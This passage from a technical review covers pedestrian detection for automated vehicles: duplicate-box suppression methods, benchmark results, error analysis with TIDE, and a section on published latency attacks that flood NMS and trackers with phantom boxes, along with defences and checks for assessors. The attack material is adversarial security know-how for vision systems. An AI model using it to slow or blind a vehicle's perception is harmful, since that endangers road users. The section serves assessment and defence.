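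Suppose candidate 1 has a box on the left person with a score of 0.95 and one on the right person with a score of 0.90, and candidate 2 has boxes on the same two people with lower scores. The software first keeps candidate 1's box on the left person. It then uses that box to delete both of candidate 2's boxes, but it can't use it to delete candidate 1's box on the right person. The output has one box for each person.

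The protection fails if candidate 1 predicts only the left person. Its box then suppresses candidate 2's box on the right person, as in standard NMS. A group of three is also a problem because each candidate has only two slots, although Chu and colleagues found that two were enough for almost all candidates in CrowdHuman, CityPersons and COCO. If both slots predict the same lone jogger, the duplicate box remains because Set NMS never compares two boxes from the same candidate. Chu and colleagues rarely saw this, but they offer an optional second prediction stage to correct it.

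On CrowdHuman, CrowdDet raised average precision by 4.5 points (4.9 with the optional stage) and recall among overlapping people by 8.9 points. On CityPersons, it raised average precision by 0.9 points and lowered the log-average miss rate by 1.0. It adds negligible computation. These results are from 2020, but the method was still competitive in 2025, when CrowdDet combined with Zhao and colleagues' density methods had the highest average precision in their comparison, at 92.2.

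### Learning the suppression rule

All of these rules contain numbers that an engineer sets by hand. GossipNet, published by Hosang and colleagues in 2017, learns the rule from examples instead. It takes the detector's boxes and scores, compares each box with its neighbours and gives each a new score. Training rewards one high score per object and penalises any other high scores.

GossipNet has not done well in dense crowds. Zhao and colleagues list an average precision of 80.4 and a log-average miss rate of 49.4 on CrowdHuman, compared with 85.8 and 42.9 for a two-stage detector with standard NMS. But its Jaccard index was better, at 81.6 compared with 79.8, so GossipNet may be more useful than the other two scores suggest when run at one well-chosen confidence threshold.

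Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram (2026), in *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection*, adapted the idea to lidar. Their version, GossipNet3D, works on boxes seen from above:

1. A small network turns each box's position, size, direction, speed, class and score into a list of 64 numbers.
2. For every other box within 5 metres, another small network combines the two lists with the distance and the differences in size and direction, and produces a message.
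3. The software keeps the largest value at each position across all messages and adds the result to the box's own list.
4. After four rounds of this, a final network raises or lowers the box's score, and the software outputs the 300 boxes with the highest new scores.

A second version, D2D-Rescore, uses self-attention, which adds to each box's list a weighted mixture of information from all the boxes in the scene. The network learns the weights.

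Training either version requires deciding which boxes are correct. Osterburg and colleagues match boxes to real objects of the same class, starting with the highest-scoring box, first within 0.5 metres and then within 1, 2 and 4 metres. A second matching stage ignores the class. If the detector labels a cyclist as a pedestrian and has no correctly labelled box for the cyclist, the first stage alone would treat the box as false, and training would lower its score. The second stage counts the box as correct, so it stays in the output with the wrong label.

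For a planner, a mislabeled cyclist is usually better than a missed one. Osterburg and colleagues chose the second stage for safety, accepting a marginal loss in the benchmark score. Their comparison of training methods doesn't measure this stage separately, so its benefit is plausible but unproven.

On nuScenes, a driving dataset, the learned rules improved on a standard method that deletes boxes whose centres are too close together:

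| Method | Mean average precision | Pedestrians | Bicycles | Time on graphics processor | Time on ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based NMS | 56.2 | 83.6 | 36.9 | 14.8 ms | 4.7 ms |
| D2D-Rescore | 57.5 | 84.5 | 40.5 | 6.7 ms | 9.4 ms |
| GossipNet3D | 58.4 | 85.3 | 43.4 | 7.8 ms | 180.7 ms |

The results don't transfer directly to camera images. Seen from above, the boxes of two objects overlap only if the objects have collided, so the couple's problem never arises. This is probably also why an adapted Soft-NMS, with a mean average precision of 53.7, did worse here than the standard method.

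### Training for one box per person

DETR and its successors avoid suppression by matching each object to one query in training. The software chooses the set of pairs with the smallest total mismatch between predictions and objects. This is bipartite matching, because each pair joins members of two separate groups, the queries and the objects.

A small example uses three boxes from the previous section. The two pedestrians are 12 pixels apart. Box A fits the left one exactly, box B fits the right one exactly, and box C is a duplicate on the left one, 4 pixels out of place. Their scores are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. DETR's actual cost also includes the distance between the coordinates, but a simplified version is enough here:

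cost = (1 − score) + (1 − IoU)

| Query | Cost for left pedestrian | Cost for right pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.48 |

There are six ways to give each pedestrian a different query. Matching A to the left pedestrian and B to the right gives the lowest total, 0.15. Matching C to the left and B to the right gives the next lowest, 0.43. Query C therefore gets the label "no object" and training lowers its score, even though its box has an IoU of 0.82 with the left pedestrian. Greedy NMS with a threshold of 0.5 would have deleted B.

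On the road there are no ground-truth boxes, so the software can't run this matching. The network itself has to give C a low score, although C's patch of the image looks almost the same as A's. It does this through self-attention between the queries, which passes information about A's position and confidence to query C. The network learns during training to lower a query's score when a better query covers the same person.

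*DS-Det* (Cao, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing self-attention from DINO, a successor of DETR. Average precision on COCO fell from 49.0 to 44.1, but average recall only from 72.7 to 72.1. The detector still found nearly as many objects as before, but it output many more false boxes.

#### When two queries are too similar

Self-attention cannot separate identical queries, a weakness that matters most in crowds. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) point out in *MDS-DETR* that an ordinary decoder, the part of the network that updates the queries, treats them as an unordered set. Two identical queries therefore produce identical outputs, and training cannot make the decoder rank one above the other.

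Huang and colleagues worked out in 2025 what training does in this extreme case. Suppose two identical queries cover one pedestrian, and both output the score p. The matching rewards one of them and penalises the other, so their combined loss is

L = −ln p − ln(1 − p)

The slope of the loss is 1/(1 − p) − 1/p, which is zero at p = 0.5. Training pushes both scores down when p is above 0.5 and up when it is below, so both queries end at 0.5. The pedestrian then gets a duplicate box if the confidence threshold is 0.4, and is missed entirely if it is 0.6.

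Real queries are rarely identical, but Huang and colleagues found that queries whose boxes overlap more also tend to have more similar contents. Their detector therefore adds a distinguishing code to each query, based on the differences between that query and more confident queries nearby. On CrowdHuman with 500 queries, this raised average precision from 92.6 to 93.6 and lowered the log-average miss rate from 43.1 to 39.2, compared with Deformable DETR, a widely used successor of DETR.

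The number of queries also limits how many boxes the detector can output, because each query can output only one. The original DETR, with 100 queries, reached an average precision of only 75.9 on CrowdHuman. Deformable DETR gained 5 points when its queries rose from 100 to 500, but only another 0.2 when they rose to 1,000.

#### One-to-one branches in YOLO

YOLOv10 (2024) brought one-to-one training to the YOLO series. Like YOLO26, it trains a one-to-one branch alongside a branch that learns from several positives per object. Both branches rank candidates by a combination of score and IoU, so the one-to-one branch's positive is normally also the top-ranked candidate in the other branch. At inference, YOLOv10 runs only the one-to-one branch.

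These branches have no queries that exchange information about their boxes. Each candidate's score depends on the features around its grid position, and the network has to learn to predict from those features whether a neighbouring candidate is better. Chu and colleagues saw a similar difficulty in the first two YOLO versions, which also tied each object to one candidate. The network could not reliably determine whether another candidate had already detected the same person, and those versions still used NMS. The newer training separates the scores much better, but an assessor should test it on overlapping pedestrians and not rely on COCO results.

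### When adding NMS still helps

Many recent detectors combine one-to-one training with branches or layers that learn from several positives per object. Cao and colleagues warn that if both kinds of training share the same weights, the network receives conflicting training signals and outputs several boxes for one object. To avoid this, they use the early decoder layers to locate objects, with several queries per object, and the later layers to remove the duplicates.

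The MDS-DETR detector of Lee and colleagues has a similar division. Its first five decoder layers learn from up to six queries per object. The sixth sorts the queries by confidence and lets each one receive information only from those ranked above it, so it can treat even two identical boxes differently. The top-ranked query on a person has no better query for that person to attend to, so the layer also contains ten learned "true positive" tokens. The query attends to these instead, which leaves its score almost unchanged.

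Lee and colleagues then measured the output of each layer with and without NMS:

| Output on COCO | Mean average precision without NMS | With NMS |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, several queries per object | 15.1 | 47.5 |
| Layer 5, several queries per object | 11.4 | 49.7 |
| Layer 6, one query per object | 49.8 | 49.6 |

Without NMS, the score falls from layer 1 to layer 5, because the later, better layers put more good boxes on each object. NMS is therefore essential at these layers. At layer 6, it slightly lowers the overall score. It raises average precision from 67.1 to 67.4 when a match requires an IoU of only 0.5, but lowers it from 54.2 to 53.0 when a match requires 0.75. The likely explanation is that a few duplicates remain after layer 6, and NMS sometimes deletes the better-placed box when it removes them.

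NMS would have many more chances to delete a real neighbour's box in a crowd than in COCO. Chu and colleagues count 0.015 strongly overlapping pairs per image and class in COCO, against 2.40 pairs per image in CrowdHuman. In *Order Matters*, only the highest NMS thresholds helped on CrowdHuman, which suggests that any NMS added to a one-to-one detector should remove only nearly identical boxes.

An assessor can't tell from a detector's name whether it needs NMS. If a developer exports the wrong branch of a YOLO26 model without NMS, or takes the output of an earlier decoder layer, each pedestrian may get several boxes. If someone adds NMS at 0.5 to a one-to-one branch out of habit, it again removes the box for one person in the couple.

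### Results on crowded pedestrians

For each method, the table compares a detector that uses it with a similar one that doesn't, on CrowdHuman's validation images. The baselines differ, so the change within a row is more informative than the difference between rows. The before and after figures for Soft-NMS come from two different papers.

| Method | Average precision | Log-average miss rate | Jaccard index |
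|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-NMS (2017) | 85.8 → 88.2 | 42.9 → 42.9 | 79.8 → 79.8 |
| Adaptive NMS (2019) | 84.9 → 84.7 | 46.3 → 47.7 | – |
| Visible-part suppression (2020) | 85.6 → 89.3 | 44.2 → 43.4 | – |
| CrowdDet (2020) | 85.8 → 90.7 | 42.9 → 41.4 | 79.8 → 82.4 |
| Density-guided NMS (2025) | 89.5 → 90.4 | 41.7 → 41.9 | 80.4 → 81.7 |
| Distinguishing codes for queries (2025) | 92.6 → 93.6 | 43.1 → 39.2 | 82.9 → 84.3 |

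Query-based detectors now have the highest average precision, but they don't always have a better miss rate. Without the distinguishing codes, Deformable DETR has a higher average precision than CrowdDet (92.6 against 90.7) but a worse miss rate (43.1 against 41.4), because it finds more people overall but also produces more false boxes with high confidence. With the codes, it beats CrowdDet on both measures.

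If a deployed detector can't be retrained, the realistic choices are separate thresholds for each class, Soft-NMS with a newly tuned confidence threshold, or a learned rule that runs after the detector. If retraining is possible, CrowdDet is a modest change to a two-stage detector, and there is good evidence that it works on both crowds and street scenes. For a new detector, one-to-one training is the more natural choice, and it also removes non-max suppression, whose running time grows with the number of boxes.

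| Option | What it needs | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Standard NMS | One threshold, or one per class | Deletes close neighbours or keeps duplicates, depending on the threshold |
| Soft-NMS | A newly tuned confidence threshold | Neighbours whose lowered scores fall below the threshold, and duplicates whose scores stay above it |
| Density-based thresholds | Retraining with a density output | Duplicates in crowds, and lost neighbours when the density or the boxes are slightly wrong |
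| Visible-part suppression | Labels for visible parts and retraining with a second box per person | Lost neighbours whose visible rectangles overlap, and duplicates on people who are barely visible |
| CrowdDet | Retraining with two predictions per candidate | Lost neighbours that the winning candidate did not report, and occasional double boxes from one candidate |
| Learned suppression | Training data for a separate network, but no change to the detector | Wrong scores in scenes unlike the training data, with weak results so far in dense crowds |
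| DETR and its successors | Retraining and enough queries for the busiest scene | Duplicates or low scores where queries are too similar |
| MDS-DETR | Retraining with an ordered final layer | A few duplicates on COCO, with the effect on crowded pedestrians still to be tested |
| One-to-one branch of YOLOv10 or YOLO26 | Training with two branches and a check that the right one is in use | Some duplicates where neighbouring candidates look alike, and slightly lower accuracy than YOLO26's NMS branch |

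## Checking processing time and resistance to attack

The running time of NMS depends on the scene. The network does the same amount of calculation for an empty road as for a crowded crossing, but NMS has more boxes to compare at the crossing. Someone who can alter the image can exploit this to delay the boxes until they are too late to be useful.

### Why the run time varies

In each round, NMS compares the highest-scoring box with every box still on the list. If n candidates all show one pedestrian, the first round deletes the rest after n − 1 comparisons. If no two candidates overlap enough for deletion, each round takes only one box off the list, and the total number of comparisons is

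(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1) / 2

For 100 candidates, NMS needs between 99 and 4,950 comparisons. For 10,000 candidates, it needs between 9,999 and 49,995,000. In the worst case, a hundred times as many candidates means about ten thousand times as many comparisons.

In the worst case, the number of comparisons in non-max suppression grows quadratically with the number of candidate boxes, because the comparisons from successive rounds add up. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same conclusion. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) calls the worst case factorial, which would be much faster growth, but that would require the comparisons from each round to multiply.

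Chen and colleagues measured the processing time of non-max suppression on a graphics processor. The time stays flat up to a certain number of candidates, because fixed overheads dominate. Beyond that number, which depends on the hardware, the time grows with the square of the number of candidates. The number of candidates changed the time by a factor of up to 20, but the number of surviving boxes changed it by a factor of only about 2, because the software calculates the IoU of every pair regardless of how many boxes survive.

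Ordinary images seldom come close to the worst case for non-max suppression (NMS). On 1,000 unaltered COCO images, the small detector YOLOv5s took between 14.1 and 16.9 milliseconds (ms) per image, including NMS. On driving images, Shapira and colleagues counted about 80 candidate boxes per image after the confidence threshold. The same network can output up to 25,200 candidates, and lowering the threshold to find more pedestrians sends more of these candidates to NMS.

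### What a late frame costs

A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second, or about 1.4 centimetres per millisecond.

| Extra delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|
| 33 ms (one image at 30 per second) | 0.46 m |
| 100 ms | 1.4 m |
| 200 ms | 2.8 m |
| 500 ms | 6.9 m |
| 2.5 s | 35 m |

Delays can also build up. Suppose the camera delivers an image every 33 ms and the detector needs 218 ms for each. Software that processes every image in order falls another 185 ms behind with each one, so after ten images it is 1.85 seconds behind and the car has travelled a further 26 metres. Software that always takes the newest image avoids the backlog but uses only one image in six or seven.

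### Attacks on NMS

Researchers have shown that small changes to an image's pixels can make NMS fail or slow down. The attacker usually calculates these changes from the detector's parameters, and so has to know which detector the car uses.

In *Daedalus*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) altered images so that the detector produced many very small, high-scoring boxes. Such boxes hardly overlap, so NMS keeps them. Changing the suppression threshold made little difference to the stronger versions of the attack, and Soft-NMS did not stop the attack either.

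Phantom Sponges and Overload aim to increase processing time by filling the image with thousands of ghost detections for NMS to process. Phantom Sponges uses one pattern for all images, so it can run on live video, while Overload calculates a new pattern for each image. Phantom Sponges is also designed to preserve the boxes on real objects.

| Attack | Detectors | Measured effect | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
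| Daedalus (2019) | YOLOv3, SSD, RetinaNet | On YOLOv3, 90% to 99.9% of output boxes were false, and mean average precision fell from 45–59 to between 0 and 18 | Digital, plus a demonstration with a printed poster indoors |
| Phantom Sponges (2022) | YOLOv3, YOLOv4, YOLOv5 | On driving video, YOLOv5 slowed from about 40 to 16 images per second | Digital |
| Overload (2023) | YOLOv5s, YOLOv5n | On a small onboard computer, median time per image rose from 16.4 to 218 ms and from 11.5 to 129 ms | Digital |

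"Digital" means that the researchers changed the image data, not the scene in front of the camera. To do the same to a car, an attacker would need access to the camera, its software or the connection between them.

An attack that slows the detector a lot also tends to make it miss most objects. When Phantom Sponges raised the number of candidates to 9,000, NMS took 13 ms instead of 2.2 ms, and the detector still found 77% of the objects it had found before. With 19,200 candidates, NMS took 37 ms, and the detector found only 18% of those objects. A monitor that checks for a sudden loss of tracked objects might detect the second attack, but would be less likely to detect the first.

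The slowdown also depends on the hardware. Overload made YOLOv5s ten times slower on the onboard computer (from 23 to 230 ms in a test of the whole pipeline), but only about three to six times slower on larger graphics processors.

A later re-test casts doubt on how practical these attacks are. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Monteuuis and colleagues ran four published NMS attacks, including these three, against 15 YOLO models. The attacks did not carry over to other YOLO versions or sizes. The single-pattern attacks also failed on images from a different dataset, even when both datasets showed road traffic. Monteuuis and colleagues concluded that if NMS runs on a graphics processor, an attack can't produce enough candidates to exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 ms.

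That conclusion is less reassuring for a car than it sounds, because it comes from timing NMS with artificial boxes rather than running each attack on each computer, and it covers only YOLO detectors. The 100 ms limit is also three times the interval between images at 30 per second. The attacks' failure to transfer between detectors is better evidence, but it protects a car only as long as the attacker doesn't know which detector it uses or can't obtain a copy. Shapira and colleagues found that a pattern calculated for YOLOv5 had no effect on YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, but a pattern calculated for all three slowed all of them.

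### Detectors without NMS

A detector that outputs one box per object has no NMS to overload. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether this solves the problem. They altered driving images for two one-to-one YOLO detectors and for RT-DETR, and timed each detector together with the tracker that used its output on an onboard computer. Detection time stayed within 1% of normal, but the tracker slowed down.

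To link boxes between images, the tracker compares every new box with every track, its record of an object found in earlier images. Ten boxes and 10 tracks make 100 pairs, and 100 of each make 10,000. The table shows the combined slowdown of the detector and ByteTrack, a common tracker, and the share of images that took longer than 33 ms. The weaker attack changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, which people can't see, and the stronger one by at most 32.

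| Detector | Slowdown, weaker attack | Late images | Slowdown, stronger attack | Late images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10-n | 1.47× | 0% | 6.90× | 62% |
| YOLO26-n | 1.18× | 0% | 3.10× | 0% |
| RT-DETR-l | 1.09× | 0% | 1.90× | 26% |

So removing NMS moves the weak point, but the invisible version of the attack did little harm with this tracker. With the OC-SORT tracker, the stronger attack slowed YOLOv10-n by a factor of 13.5, and every image was processed late. All these tests were digital, and the attacker knew the detector.

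In the same experiments, the BoT-SORT tracker combined with RT-DETR-l missed the 33 ms deadline on 70% of images under an attack that slowed the system by only 1%. BoT-SORT first corrects for the camera's own movement, which takes a long time whatever the scene. This combination is too slow for 30 images per second on this computer, even without an attack.

Phantom boxes do more damage when the system also tracks objects, because a tracker keeps a lost object, often for 30 images, in case it reappears. Even if the detector is limited to 500 boxes per image, an attacker could in principle build up 30 × 500 = 15,000 tracks. *SlowTrack* (2023) introduced this kind of attack and reports a 95% crash rate in its system-level tests. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, those tests ran in a driving simulator. *SlowTrack* leaves open whether the attack would work in the physical world.

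*SlowPerception* (2024) describes a physical test in which a projector cast patterns into driving scenes, which a camera filmed from a car's point of view. Processing took 2.5 seconds on average, with about 1,900 tracks in memory. This is the strongest physical evidence of a delay, although the collisions that the survey attributes to the attack were also simulated.

### Defences and their price

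#### A cap on the number of boxes

Capping the number of candidates passed to NMS limits its work. If only the 1,000 highest-scoring candidates go in, NMS makes at most 499,500 comparisons. The cap has no effect on an ordinary image with 80 candidates. But if an attack adds 9,000 phantom candidates, a half-hidden pedestrian whose best box scores 0.30 may not make the top 1,000. The cap would then discard all the pedestrian's boxes, so the car would miss the pedestrian even though the attack failed to slow down processing.

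To choose the cap, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, start from the time available:

αC² / S + βC / B < T − T_network

C is the number of candidates, S is the speed at which the hardware calculates IoUs, and B is the rate of data transfer between the GPU and the CPU. T is the time allowed per image, T_network is the time the network needs, and α and β are constants fitted to measurements. The second term matters because moving the data takes longer than the calculation on powerful GPUs, so a faster processor alone may not help.

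Measurements by Shapira and colleagues give a rough example. Their detector took 24.7 ms to process an unaltered video image, including 3 ms for NMS, so the other steps took 21.7 ms. At 30 images per second, each image can take at most 33.3 ms, which leaves 11.6 ms for NMS. NMS took 13 ms with 9,000 candidates, so the cap on candidates would have to be somewhat below 9,000 on that computer.

A cap on the number of boxes after NMS is easy to confuse with a cap before it, but it limits the tracker's work, not that of NMS. The Ultralytics software for YOLO detectors has both. By default, it outputs at most 300 boxes. Its cap before NMS is 30,000, which has no effect on YOLOv5 or YOLOv8 because YOLOv5 never passes on more than about 25,000 candidates and YOLOv8 no more than 8,000.

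In their TrackFlood tests, Gu and colleagues also limited the number of boxes passed from the detector to the tracker. With RT-DETR-l, a limit of 10 boxes reduced the slowdown from 8% to 1%, but let through only 42% of the boxes on unaltered images. The benefit doesn't justify losing so many boxes, since the 8% slowdown was less than 2 ms, or under 3 centimetres of travel. A limit of 40 kept 97% of the boxes but hardly reduced the slowdown. They counted boxes without checking them against real objects, so the figures don't measure how many pedestrians the limit removed.

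#### Limits inside the tracker

A cap on boxes per image doesn't fully protect the tracker, because tracks accumulate across images. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits how many tracks and boxes the tracker compares, and deletes suspicious new tracks when the load stays unusually high. Under a SlowTrack attack, these measures cut tracking time from 140 to 6.3 ms.

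On unaltered video, TrackShield lowered the tracker's accuracy score by 1.06 points, from 57.6. It does much more harm during an attack, because it deletes every new track while the alarm lasts, including those of real people. The average number of tracks fell from 20.5 in normal operation to 1.8. A car with this defence would react on time to the few objects it still tracked, but a pedestrian who stepped into view during the attack would not be tracked.

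#### A time budget

The software can also stop processing an image when it reaches a time limit. This prevents a backlog but leaves an incomplete list of boxes, or none at all, for that image. Shapira and colleagues object that interrupting detection every few images achieves the attacker's goal. Chen and colleagues add that engineers have to reset the limit for each type of hardware. A time limit is still worth having, provided the vehicle treats a missing result as a fault rather than as evidence that the road is empty.

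#### Training against latency attacks

Wang and colleagues trained detectors on images altered to produce phantom boxes, so that the network learned to give those boxes low scores. On an onboard computer under attack, the trained detector processed 43 images per second instead of 13. The training reduces accuracy on unaltered images, though by less than two earlier defences do. Unlike a cap, it sets no upper limit on the number of candidates, so NMS still isn't guaranteed to finish on time.

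### Checks for an assessor

Most of the useful checks need no attack at all:

1. Time the whole path from camera image to planner on the vehicle's own computer, with the confidence threshold and tracker it will use. Include the most crowded scenes, and look at the slowest 1% of images and the maximum as well as the average.
2. Feed NMS artificial boxes in increasing numbers, up to the most the network can output. Do this once with identical boxes and once with boxes that don't overlap. The results show how many candidates fit into the time available.
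3. Find every cap, note whether it comes before or after NMS, and check that the detector can actually reach it.
4. Add high-scoring phantom boxes to labelled images until each cap takes effect, and count the real pedestrians it removes, especially partly hidden ones.
5. Give the tracker its maximum number of boxes for longer than it remembers lost objects. A test of a few images would miss the build-up.
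6. Delay and drop images on purpose, and check whether the vehicle slows down, relies on other sensors or carries on as if the road were clear.

A detector without NMS doesn't need the second check, but it still needs the others. If the safety case also has to cover deliberate attacks, security specialists should compute the attacks for the exact detector version in the car. An attack computed for another version will probably fail, and its failure wouldn't show that the detector is robust.

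## Sorting a detector's errors and tracing their causes

In the crossing example, the usual evaluation counts three errors: the jogger's second box, the neighbour's deleted box and the error on the child behind the van. They need different repairs, but an accuracy score combines them into one number. An assessor can first sort the errors by how they look in the output, then examine the detector's intermediate results to find which part caused each one.

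### Six types of error

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) sorts all false positives and misses into six types. Its software needs only the detector's output and the ground-truth boxes, so it works for any detector.

| Type | Rule |
|---|---|
| Classification | The box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class |
| Localisation | The box has an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of the right class |
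| Both | The box has an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of another class |
| Duplicate | The box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of the right class, but a higher-scoring box already matches that object |
| Background | The box has an IoU of at most 0.1 with every object |
| Missed | No box matches the object, and no classification or localisation error accounts for it |

The jogger's head-and-trunk box, with an IoU of 0.55, is a duplicate. The neighbour and the child are missed objects. The courier's partial box has an IoU of 0.60, so it isn't an error.

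TIDE's duplicate count alone understates how often one person gets two boxes. A second box that covers only the top 45% of the jogger counts as a localisation error, not a duplicate, because its IoU with her ground-truth box is below 0.5. Many of the second boxes that survive NMS are probably classified this way.

A box around a pedestrian's head might be a third as wide and an eighth as high as the ground-truth box. Its IoU is then 1/24, or about 0.04, which makes it a background error. The box does contain part of a real person, so only some background errors are ghost detections.

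### Weighing each type of error

A false box with a high score usually lowers average precision more than one with a low score, so a simple count doesn't show how much each type matters to the metric. TIDE instead repairs all errors of one type and measures the gain:

gain = average precision after the repair − average precision before it

TIDE's repair depends on the type of error. It corrects the label of a misclassified box and moves a badly placed box onto its object. If either repair creates a duplicate, it deletes the lower-scoring box. It also deletes existing duplicates, background boxes, and boxes that are both misclassified and badly placed. It leaves missed objects out of the number of real objects used in the calculation.

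Average precision at the crossing was 0.60. Deleting the jogger's duplicate box doesn't change it. Removing the two missed people from the count raises it by 0.40, to 1.0, because the boxes for the remaining three people all rank above the first false box.

Each repair starts from the detector's original output. An older COCO tool instead repairs the error types one after another, which exaggerates the effect of the later ones because fewer other errors remain by then. When Bolya and colleagues swapped the order of two repairs, the apparent effect of background errors fell sharply.

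The table gives their results on COCO for Mask R-CNN, a version of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object. Each column uses a different IoU threshold for a match. The last six rows give the gain in points.

| Measure | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.6 | IoU 0.7 | IoU 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 61.7 | 57.1 | 49.7 | 12.0 |
| Classification | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Localisation | 6.2 | 10.6 | 18.1 | 55.1 |
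| Both | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Duplicate | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Background | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Missed | 7.0 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 4.9 |

At an IoU of 0.5, average precision plus the gains from repairing each of the six error types separately comes to 83.7, not 100. The total falls short because repairing several types together raises average precision by more than the sum of their separate gains.

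Duplicates worsen the score by only 0.2 points at a matching IoU of 0.5 and have no effect from 0.6 upwards. This is partly because 1 − IoU obeys the triangle inequality. If two boxes each have an IoU above 0.75 with the same pedestrian, their IoU with each other must be above 0.5, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 never keeps both. At a stricter matching IoU, some boxes that counted as duplicates also count as localisation errors instead.

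The suppression threshold also affects duplicate error. FCOS had the largest duplicate error of the detectors compared, and Bolya and colleagues attribute this to its NMS threshold of 0.6 instead of the usual 0.5.

Some errors come from faults in the ground truth. Bolya and colleagues inspected Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident errors of several types and found wrong or ambiguous annotations behind 57 of the background errors and 32 of the localisation errors. An assessor should therefore check the annotations behind the most confident errors before attributing them to the detector.

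### How average precision hides duplicates

The 0.2 points measure what duplicates cost in average precision, not how many there are. Suppose an image shows two pedestrians and the detector outputs three boxes:

| Box | Score | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, first pedestrian | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Duplicate, first pedestrian | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Correct, second pedestrian | 0.7 | 0.67 | 1.0 |

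The evaluation uses a precision of 1 for the first half of the recall range and 0.67 for the second half, so average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.83.

If the duplicate scores 0.6 instead of 0.8, it ranks below the correct detections of both pedestrians, so average precision is 1.0. Ten more duplicates scoring between 0.5 and 0.7 would not change that, but with a confidence threshold of 0.5, the planner would receive thirteen boxes instead of three for the two pedestrians. TIDE's gain for duplicates would not reflect them either, so an assessor also needs to count the duplicates above the vehicle's confidence threshold.

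Poudel, Simon and Linte (2026) counted errors this way in *Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models for Surgical Tool Detection*. Grounding DINO, a transformer detector that finds objects named in text, produced 2 duplicates on 1,125 test images. After further training on surgical images, it produced 79, about one in six of its 500 false boxes, although most of its other errors became less frequent. Better overall accuracy can therefore hide an increase in duplicates. The three vision-language models tested, which give boxes as text, produced no duplicates but often placed the boxes badly.

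### Error profiles of newer detectors

Other recent studies that use TIDE mostly find that misses and background errors dominate. In *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026), a modified YOLOv10 lost 10.2 points to misses and 6.4 to background errors on drone images full of small objects. Adeniji, Obasi and colleagues ran YOLOv12 on blood smears in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection* (2026). About 95% of the false boxes were background errors and the rest were localisation errors, with no duplicates.

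Wille, Fischer and Raine (2025), in *Are All Marine Species Created Equal?*, found the same two dominant error types with YOLO11 on underwater images, and the balance between them depended on the training images. When the training set included many images without scallops, the detector found 24% of the scallops, and 36% of its boxes were false. When they trained it only on images with scallops, it found 74%, but 76% of its boxes were false. Changing the training images can therefore shift a detector's errors from misses to background errors, with no change to the network.

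Errors can also change type when a detector improves. In *Bridging Object Detection and Segmentation with Polygon Detection Transformers* (2026), one model had a slightly higher localisation error than an older one, partly because it found difficult objects that would otherwise have counted as missed. The two transformer models had slightly more duplicate error than the older model, which had almost none.

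None of these results is a good estimate for pedestrians seen from a car. The closest is an older result by Bolya and colleagues on Cityscapes, the street-scene dataset that supplies CityPersons' images. Mask R-CNN made almost no background errors there but missed many objects, especially small ones. TIDE also gives a distant pedestrian the same weight as one directly in front of the car, so researchers have built separate error categories for pedestrians near the vehicle.

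### Finding the cause of a miss

TIDE puts the neighbour and the child in the same category, although the network found only one of them. Misses are harder to trace than false boxes because there is no output box to examine. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) uses the network's internal features to estimate how likely each output box is to be wrong, so it has to assess misses separately.

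Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, look for missed objects among the boxes that the detector discarded. They distinguish five causes in two-stage detectors and in one-stage detectors with anchors. Two components matter most: the classifier, which scores each candidate for each class, and the regressor, which adjusts the sides of its box. For each missed object, the procedure works like this:

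1. Take the adjusted boxes from before NMS and select those with an IoU of at least 0.5 with the missed object. If there are none, go to step 5.
2. If any selected box scores at least 0.3 for the right class, the detector had a correct box and suppressed it.
3. If not, but one scores at least 0.3 for another class, the classifier confused the object with that class.
4. If no selected box reaches 0.3 for any class, the classifier mistook the object for background.
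5. If no adjusted box fits, look at the proposals from before the adjustment. If one had an IoU of at least 0.5, the regressor spoiled it.
6. If no proposal fits either, the detector never proposed a suitable region.

The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3 are adjustable. An assessor should replace 0.3 with the vehicle's own confidence threshold, because a correct box that scores 0.4 is useless if the vehicle discards boxes that score below 0.5.

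Miller and colleagues give two miss rates for the same Faster R-CNN on COCO, 28.8% and 30.0%. The figure to use is 28.8%, because it matches the counts of 10,464 missed objects out of 36,335. RetinaNet missed 32.7%. The table divides these misses by cause and also gives results for ExDark, a collection of photographs taken in poor light.

| Cause of the miss | Faster R-CNN, COCO | RetinaNet, COCO | Faster R-CNN, dark images | RetinaNet, dark images |
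|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken for background | 58.2% | 77.9% | 54.0% | 66.9% |
| Confused with another class | 12.2% | 9.5% | 23.0% | 20.4% |
| Correct box suppressed | 7.1% | 6.6% | 13.6% | 12.7% |
| Spoiled by the regressor | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Never proposed | 20.0% | 5.9% | 7.1% | 0.0% |

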